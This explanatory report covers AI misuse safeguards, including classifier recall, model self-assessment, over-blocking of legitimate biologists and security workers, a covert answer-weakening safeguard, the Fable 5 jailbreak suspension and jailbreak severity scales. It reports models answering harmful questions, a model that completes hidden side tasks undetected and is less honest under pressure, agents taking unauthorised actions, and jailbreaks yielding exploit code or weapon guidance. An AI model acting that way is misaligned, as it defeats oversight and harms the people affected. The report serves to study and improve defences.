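Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Here the test is another classifier, and neither figure counts a hazard that both systems miss. True recall depends on two further numbers. If *r* is the share of all harmful conversations that the stronger classifier flags, and *b* is the share of the remaining ones that self-assessment flags, then:

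true recall = 0.78 × r + b × (1 − r)

If the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches none of the ones it misses, self-assessment's true recall is about 62%. If the stronger classifier catches only half, that recall falls to about 39%. Both figures assume that all of the stronger classifier's flags are correct. If some are wrong, self-assessment may have been correct not to flag those conversations.

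The false-positive rate has the same weakness. When self-assessment flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, it counts as a false positive. In practice, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find misuse that other tools overlooked, so *b* may well be above zero. But Claude learned the task by imitating a stronger model and has probably picked up some of its blind spots, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between systems developed separately. To estimate what both miss, Anthropic would need cases from another source, such as red-teamers, police investigations or experts who plant known hazards in the traffic.

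Self-assessment also relies on Claude to judge itself honestly. A jailbreak prompt that gets Claude to give a harmful answer might also get it to describe the conversation as harmless. A separate classifier may understand less, but O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that it does not share the state of a model that has just been jailbroken.

There is some evidence that models can recognise a question as harmful and still answer it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Although this is a flaw in a chatbot, it is useful for self-assessment, because a model that has answered a harmful question may still recognise that it did so. These results do not show that a model can still recognise harm under a determined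 attack. When Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block attacks in real time, it stopped only about a third of those that would otherwise have succeeded.

The problem is harder when the model itself misbehaves. Self-assessment has caught agents taking actions that users had not authorised, but a model that learned to deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, a later model than the one in the test, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was also unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without being detected, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. O'Shei recommends using self-assessment alongside independent checks, as Anthropic does.

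### Turning misses into training data

Once reviewers confirm a miss, the developer has to find the cause. If the constitution does not mention the hazard, the developer needs to revise it before retraining. If the constitution is clear but the classifier misclassified the text, the developer can add examples of the same kind of hazard, along with harmless look-alikes, then retrain the classifier and test it on old attacks and ordinary traffic. Anthropic followed similar steps when it revised Fable 5's biology classifier, although its aim was to block less.

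Confirmed misses come from red-teaming, self-assessment and investigations of real attackers. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth each attacker gained from AI. Such estimates can help a developer decide which misses to fix first, since a miss that gave an attacker little help is less urgent than one that made an attack possible.

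A retrained classifier may recognise the new examples without recognising the next attack of the same kind. To check for this, the developer should test the classifier on confirmed misses that were kept out of the training data, preferably including every example of some types of disguise. Retraining can also make the classifier flag harmless texts that resemble the new examples, and if the developer raises the threshold to compensate, the classifier may miss attacks it used to catch.

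The misses available for retraining are also a biased sample, because they include only those that someone found. Mowshowitz concludes from the August risk report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and he doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what is possible. A classifier trained on the easier discoveries could score well on all known attacks and still be vulnerable to a more skilled attacker.

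Some misses should not become training examples. If an attacker splits a project into 40 requests that each look like ordinary science, labelling them all "harmful" would teach the classifier to block ordinary science. Retraining would not have helped with the contractor platforms either, because the classifiers were not running there.

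## How do classifiers affect people with legitimate reasons to ask?

A security engineer who wants to fix weaknesses in an open-source program may ask a model to find them, and a thief looking for a way in may send the same request, word for word. A classifier that uses only the text of the request has to give both the same score, however well it is trained. If 999 engineers and one thief send the request, the developer can block all 1,000 of them or none.

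Knowing who is asking, and whether the system's owner has agreed, would distinguish the engineer from the thief. But either could add a sentence claiming permission, and models don't reliably judge such claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

Classifiers block legitimate users either by mistake, which a better classifier could avoid, or because the developer has deliberately blocked a whole kind of work that a few dangerous people also ask for. The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 produced many blocks of both kinds.

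### Four categories of cyber request

When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension of nearly three weeks, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a victim's network | Block everything |
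| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it has checked |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
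| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates, taking malware apart to study it | Allow everything |

Even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic blocks them because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. In the high-risk category, attackers and defenders benefit more evenly. Penetration testers imitate attackers, so their legitimate requests for help look like requests from attackers.

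Under the rule on finding flaws, searching for a certain kind of flaw moves from high risk to low risk once another company's model can find it, even though the request is worded the same. The wording also rarely shows how well hidden a flaw is. In September 2026, Anthropic stopped distinguishing between high-risk and low-risk searches of source code. It lets all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, but not write exploits for them.

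### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers have a safety margin, so they let through only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the requests scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 is harmful. A developer who lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 then blocks 999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That may be worthwhile if the harmful request could lead to an attack on a power grid, but the 999 other users don't get the help they asked for.

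The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic classes the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

Before restoring the model, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one of these reported techniques. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so it affects programmers whose work has nothing to do with security.

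### What users met at launch

When Fable 5 launched, its fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable. According to Anthropic, its own apps switched models automatically, but software that called Fable 5 through the company's programming interface got a refusal unless the programmer had set up a switch to another model.

The rate Anthropic reported at launch, under 5% of sessions, includes blocks that Anthropic intended, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or exploits. Suppose 2% of sessions concern biology and 90% of those trigger the classifier. Those sessions would add only 1.8 percentage points to the average, even though nearly every biologist would have been blocked.

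Some of the blocks were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, but got a normal answer a day later. Mike Famulare, who studies disease modelling at an institute within the Gates Foundation, complained that Fable 5 was falling back to another model in Claude Code. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the fallback could happen on a user's first message. Because the classifiers also check files, a biologist's project folder might trigger a block whatever the biologist types.

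Security workers had been complaining since April, when Anthropic added blocking classifiers to an earlier model, Opus 4.7. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code about a computer worm that attacks Claude Code and getting a policy warning instead of an answer. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes encountering the same classifiers. It argues that AI agents greatly speed up authorised attacks on a client's systems, so professionals lose a lot when a classifier blocks that work.

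The blocks also interfered with testing of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or the service passed them to Opus 4.8. When the service does this, the test score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%.

### Anthropic's replies

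Anthropic has largely accepted that the safeguards were too broad. It argues that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Launching with a broad one gave most people the model sooner but left biologists worse off.

Anthropic has been less convincing when it treats the complaints as a sign of quality, because a classifier can annoy many people and still miss attacks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that the company's safeguards were so strong that many users had complained about their breadth, but red-teaming results are better evidence of strength.

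Anthropic has since narrowed both sets of safeguards. The August change to the biology classifier mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It also describes the change as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, partly because the model is now allowed to look for flaws in software. Allowing this work removes blocks without making the classifier better at recognising harm, so the 60% doesn't measure how much detection improved. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to a weaker model. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1, and its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

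### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had another classifier for requests to help build frontier language models, the most capable ones. It covered tasks such as setting up infrastructure to train a very large model or designing AI chips. Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers whose models posed similar risks but lacked similar safeguards.

At first, when this classifier raised a flag, the service weakened the answer without telling the user, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated in the original system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

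The 0.03% figure is the share of all traffic affected by one hidden safeguard, while the 5% figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards triggered. One session can contain hundreds of requests, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The hidden safeguard didn't switch models, so Anthropic's count of sessions with a fallback could not include it. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5 in all the other sessions was therefore slightly too broad.

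Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers reacted fiercely to the hidden limits, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote about the limits in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views, and criticized the hidden limits most strongly. Someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may abandon a good idea or publish a misleading test of the model.

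Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard needs a robust classifier, which takes time to get right, because users can see when a request is blocked and try different wording. Users can't test a hidden safeguard this way, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and launch sooner with very few false positives.

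The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It gave no new percentage in the revised system card, so the 0.03% figure applies only to the version it withdrew. Outsiders also had little chance to check the claim of "very few false positives", because users couldn't see flags and so couldn't report mistaken ones. The visible version may make more mistakes, but users can now complain about them or take the task to another model.

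Making the safeguard visible left open whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the restriction. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic lets its own staff use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would concentrate power in the leading company. Anthropic's concern about less careful rivals is a reason to restrict those rivals, but it doesn't address Howard's objection to Anthropic's own advantage.

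### Scientists whose purpose is unclear

A developer can also block a scientist's request without knowing whether the research would have led to a weapon or a vaccine. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 includes a request it blocked for help writing a grant application. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The research concerned how easily the virus spreads and how well it escapes the immune system. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but said it could also make the virus more dangerous.

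ABC News reported no evidence that the applicant intended harm. Outside reviewers read grant applications, so a secret weapons project would be unlikely to submit one, though it might still do so to get public money. Under Anthropic's policy, the block was correct whatever the applicant intended, because the policy covers the research itself.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* treats the report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That seems right for the cyberattacks in the report, but the biology cases support only the weaker conclusion that researchers ask for help with work that could also be misused. Anthropic itself wrote that beneficial and harmful uses of biology are often hard to tell apart.

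A company that mistakes a scientist for a threat could report them as well as refuse to answer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that Anthropic shared intelligence from the report's cases with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. When a company is unsure of someone's intent, blocking their request is easier to defend than reporting them.

### Checking the answer instead of the question

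Some false positives arise because an input classifier flags a prompt without seeing the model's answer. A question may sound dangerous even when the model would have answered it harmlessly, with a warning or a refusal. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) built OutGuard, a detector that estimates from the model's activations, as it produces an answer, whether that answer will be harmful. They trained a small classifier for each layer of the model, kept those that did well on held-out examples, and combined their predictions by vote.

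OutGuard was tested on two open models that accept images and text, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. The table shows how often OutGuard flagged safe cases, compared with the lowest rate among five other detectors.

| Test | OutGuard on LLaVA | Best other detector | OutGuard on Qwen | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data similar to the training set | 7.5% | 11.2% | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Data from new sources | 20.8% | 27.9% | 25.6% | 43.8% |
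| Harmless questions that sound harmful | 58.4% | 70.8% | 63.2% | 77.6% |

On data similar to its training set, OutGuard missed 5.5% of harmful answers from LLaVA and 1.2% from Qwen. In the first two rows, the best competitor was an older detector that Li and Zhan had retrained on OutGuard's data and labels. The detectors they did not retrain flagged more than 60% of safe cases in the first test, but that figure exaggerates the harm to honest users because Li and Zhan counted a refusal or a warning as a safe answer. If a detector stopped a dangerous request that the model would have refused, this was counted as a false alarm, even though no legitimate user was affected.

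The last row matters most to people with legitimate questions, and OutGuard still flagged more than half in that row. Anthropic's exchange classifiers already apply the same principle. Neither approach helps a penetration tester who needs a working exploit, because the correct answer would be just as useful to a thief.

### Trusted access

Trusted access programmes supply some of the missing context by vetting users. Anthropic has exempted some users from its weapons classifiers since May 2025. At first, it vetted them by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept its information secure.

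Anthropic now runs a larger scheme for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which have covered its Mythos models as well as recent Opus and Sonnet models since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit |
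| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, after a review involving the US government | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | 25 |

Individual applicants need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation seeking Red Team Access must attest that it checks its employees' backgrounds, controls their devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

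Approved users are still subject to some oversight. Anthropic normally retains participants' data to look for misuse, though some organisations have exemptions. Retention matters because vetting establishes who someone is but not why they send a particular request, and a thief could steal an approved account. Anthropic can also withdraw access at any time. Extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage remain forbidden in every tier, and approved users may still be blocked from doing work their tier allows.

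The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for biologists and leaves the other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites life scientists to apply for access to its most capable model for biology.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. The programme offers a less restricted version of OpenAI's services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls before granting access. It runs a separate programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security workers. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who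 enrolled in OpenAI's programme and applied to Anthropic's, describes the two as similar.

These schemes favour people who can document their work through an established organisation. A freelance penetration tester can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not the tier that covers penetration testing. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Firms need separate approval to use the relaxed safeguards for clients, and nobody can yet offer them in a product that lets customers prompt the model directly. Users of Anthropic's free plan cannot apply.

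Applicants also have to wait. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Access can also depend on location or institution. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access abroad. A biologist whose institution has no service agreement with OpenAI does not qualify for its life science programme, even if the research is harmless.

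## How should the severity of a safeguard failure be rated?

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to fix it, and a government may have to decide whether people can keep using the model. In June 2026 neither had an agreed scale for these decisions, and a dispute over one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

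Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide.

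Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in a security newsletter, says the government was concerned about national security because a jailbreak might put Fable 5's offensive abilities in the wrong hands. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. But the government acted hastily. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an article from a biosecurity organisation, officials raised their concerns through back channels, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block access for foreign nationals.

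Anthropic replied that the technique had given the Amazon researchers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it asked to reproduce the exploit did so, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only routine defensive work inside its classifiers' safety margin.

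These tests come from a party to the dispute, and they address only part of the government's concern. They show that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but a technique that gets a model to look for easy flaws might also get it to look for hard ones. To rule that out, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but its announcement describes only the tests on the reported flaws.

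On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the retrained classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding than before. Resilient Cyber writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's announcement makes the weaker claim that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. A high block rate on one known technique is weak evidence that the classifier would block variants of it.

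The Commerce Department can still reimpose the controls. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, welcomed their removal but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the administration's AI policy, CyberScoop reports. While the suspension was still in force, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, called for a standing process in which the government would collect reports of jailbreaks in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

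### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic similarly concluded from the dispute that developers need a common standard to know which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments need one to know when to step in. It outlined a severity scale on the day the controls ended and published a fuller draft after Fable 5's return. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive work.

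The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many targets or kinds of attack |
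| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

Capability gain is about skill in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak might therefore produce excellent exploits, but only for someone who has spent weeks learning how to prompt the model. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only two of the 50 flaws the model lists are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two.

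The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without assigning the other scores.

An assessor can use judgement to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous enough to require a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix. Or it may combine with other known jailbreaks into something much worse.

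Anthropic proposes to use the levels to decide how fast it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels day and night.

If Anthropic's account of its tests is right, the Amazon technique would score zero or close to it for capability gain and would probably be rated CJS-0. The government is no more obliged to accept a CJS rating than it was to accept Anthropic's account in June, but officials who disagreed with a rating could at least say which score they disputed and ask for a test that would settle it.

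### The same flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw, made public in December 2021, in a logging program that a vast number of other programs rely on. Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find Log4Shell, either then or today.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
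| What else can find it | Nothing, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | High | Zero |
| Result | A more severe rating | CJS-0 |

Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4 and the jailbreak works only on this flaw. In 2021 it might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, a total of 6. Today it would score 0 for capability gain, which ends the calculation, even if the technique had become public and simple to use and so scored higher for ease and discoverability.

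The example also shows a weakness in adding the scores. A widely known trick that gives a little help with two or three simple tasks, and only after many retries, might score 1, 1, 0 and 4. Its total is also 6, so the scale would start it at the same level as the discovery of Log4Shell in 2021, which threatened computers all over the world. Anthropic's rule on judgement would let an assessor raise the rating for Log4Shell, because it was a new critical flaw in widely used software, but not lower the rating for the trick.

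### A baseline that keeps moving

Comparing a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. If every scanner can find a flaw, stopping Fable 5 from finding it protects nobody and hinders the people trying to repair it. The comparison is less suitable for judging whether AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous.

Suppose an attacker's ability with the best available tools is 50 on some scale. Eight new models are released one after another, and jailbreaking each one adds 5. Each jailbreak might earn a low rating because it adds only 5 compared with the tools already available at the time, yet together the eight raise the attacker's ability from 50 to 90.

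The severity rating also depends on which tools the baseline includes. If these include jailbroken models from rival developers, one developer's weak safeguards lower the rated severity of every other developer's failures. A company could then excuse a failure by pointing to a competitor with the same problem.

Raters could give each failure two scores for capability gain, one relative to today's tools and one relative to the tools available on a fixed date. Developers could use the first to decide what to fix, and governments could use the second to track total risk. Companies would still have to agree on which tools to include. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and suggests that common practices across the industry may help.

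The moving baseline would be a more serious problem in biology, which the CJS scale doesn't cover. Once a software flaw is public, the software's maker can release a patch, so Log4Shell's fall to CJS-0 partly reflects a real fall in danger. There is no equivalent fix for instructions on making a pathogen. If several models could give the same dangerous help, a jailbreak of any one of them would score zero for capability gain, though the danger would be as great as before.

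Capability gain is also harder to measure in biology. Anthropic could check within two weeks whether other models reproduced an exploit, because running the code shows whether it works. SecureBio notes that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so it expects dangerous capability to emerge gradually, without a clear threshold. It proposes standard tests that independent evaluators could run on every model. One existing test, BioTIER, checks whether a model still declines dangerous biology requests when they are disguised, and whether it still answers harmless ones. Such a test can show that a safeguard fails, but an assessor would still have to estimate how much the failure helps an attacker.

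### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal and its rivals

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

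The Frontier Model Forum has a wider membership than the group Anthropic named as its partners. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). Membership alone doesn't show that OpenAI or Meta endorses the system, or that any of the six has begun to rate its own failures with it. But a common rating would be useful to all of them. Members already share security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with one another, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* (2026), and with a common rating, the company receiving a jailbreak would know how urgent the sender thinks it is.

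Other organisations have their own scales, which can rank the same jailbreak differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score that rises with the number of models and companies a jailbreak affects, so a technique that defeats ten models is rated far more dangerous than one that defeats a single model. Breadth on the CJS scale counts targets and kinds of attack, not the number of models. The CJS rating could even fall if the ten models are equally capable, because an attacker who loses access to one can use another.

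The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The system covers AI security problems in general, including tampering with training data and agents that act against their instructions. Its founding members include people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and several US government agencies. One founding member writes in Resilient Cyber that the worst outcome would be a separate scale for every developer and regulator, leaving security teams to translate between them.

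### Lessons from software flaws

Resilient Cyber argues that because the industry will never eliminate jailbreaks, it needs a scale for rating their severity. It cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that some jailbreak always exists, but not how hard it is to find or how much harm it could do, and a severity scale has to rate both.

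Security teams have had the same problem with ordinary software for decades. CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, which lets software makers, customers and regulators discuss it in the same terms. US agencies and many companies also used the score to set repair deadlines. That worked badly, because the score measures how much damage a flaw could do in theory but doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing what to repair by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random.

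Two later systems fill some of the gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 pieces of information to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. By Resilient Cyber's account, an organisation that chooses which flaws to repair using EPSS instead of CVSS can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the work. The US government's cybersecurity agency has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision process based on an organisation's circumstances as well as the flaw.

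Resilient Cyber predicts that the CJS scale will have the same problem. None of its four axes covers what the model can access or do, yet the same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and an emergency in an agent that controls a company's live systems. The newsletter says most organisations are unlikely to add this context themselves, since few did so with CVSS.

This criticism applies more to companies that build on a model than to the developer that runs it. A software maker must persuade thousands of customers to install a patch, and each must decide how urgent it is. Anthropic can retrain a classifier once and protect everyone who uses Fable 5 through its service, so it can often fix a jailbreak without knowing how each customer uses the model. A bank whose agent moves money still has to decide whether to switch the agent off until the fix arrives.

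Developers could also measure something close to EPSS. The discoverability and ease scores are an assessor's estimates of how soon attackers might use a technique. A developer that keeps its customers' conversations could get better evidence by searching them for signs that attackers are already using the technique. The search would miss customers whose contracts forbid the developer from keeping their data, and anyone who runs a downloaded model.

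### Who assigns the score?

Two careful assessors can disagree about whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" an expert, and on the CJS scale a small disagreement can decide the result. For example, a jailbreak that works on many targets, needs little skill and is already public might score 3, 3 and 4 on those factors. If one assessor gives it 1 for capability gain, the total is 11 out of 16. If another gives it 0, the jailbreak is rated only informational.

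Developers also have a reason to prefer the lower score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave argue that companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. They add that companies often keep their grading rules secret, and that a failure in the top category at one company might barely count at another. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers. In his experience, companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are.

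The rating can also depend on how "universal" is defined. Red-teamers found one serious jailbreak in Anthropic's probe-based system. It arguably counts as universal under the usual definition, but not under the stricter one that Anthropic applied.

Under Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level, a developer can't explain away a rating of "high", but it can still reach a lower rating by giving low scores on the axes. Outsiders can check those scores more easily if the developer publishes its evidence. For capability gain, it could name the models it used for comparison and report which ones completed the same task, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report.

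Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want similar ones for other catastrophic risks. They also want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to an independent assessor. A company's leaders could overrule the assessor, but the company would have to include the decision in published statistics, so everyone could see if it downgraded often.

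Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body such as OWASP take over the scale, because people will distrust a scale controlled by the companies it rates. Anthropic has asked academics, other companies, civil society and governments for criticism. It concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect, but argues that an approximate common rating would be better than none.

In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). If officials also judge jailbreaks by unpublished criteria, a public severity scale won't help developers predict what those officials will do.

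### How outsiders can report a jailbreak

Nobody can rate the severity of a jailbreak if the developer never hears about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the ways to report jailbreaks in August 2026 and found few that they considered safe and reliable.

| Developer | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone | Unpaid; no secrecy agreement; researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
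| Anthropic and OpenAI, for CBRN weapons | Bug bounties for accepted applicants | Paid; participants sign a secrecy agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | No acknowledgement or way to follow the report |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | Excluded from its reporting programme | None |

Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people from several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. When they tried Google's feedback buttons, they could complain about a particular answer but found no way to describe a jailbreak technique.

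Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. The message included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. The company sent only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it explains any particular failure to respond.

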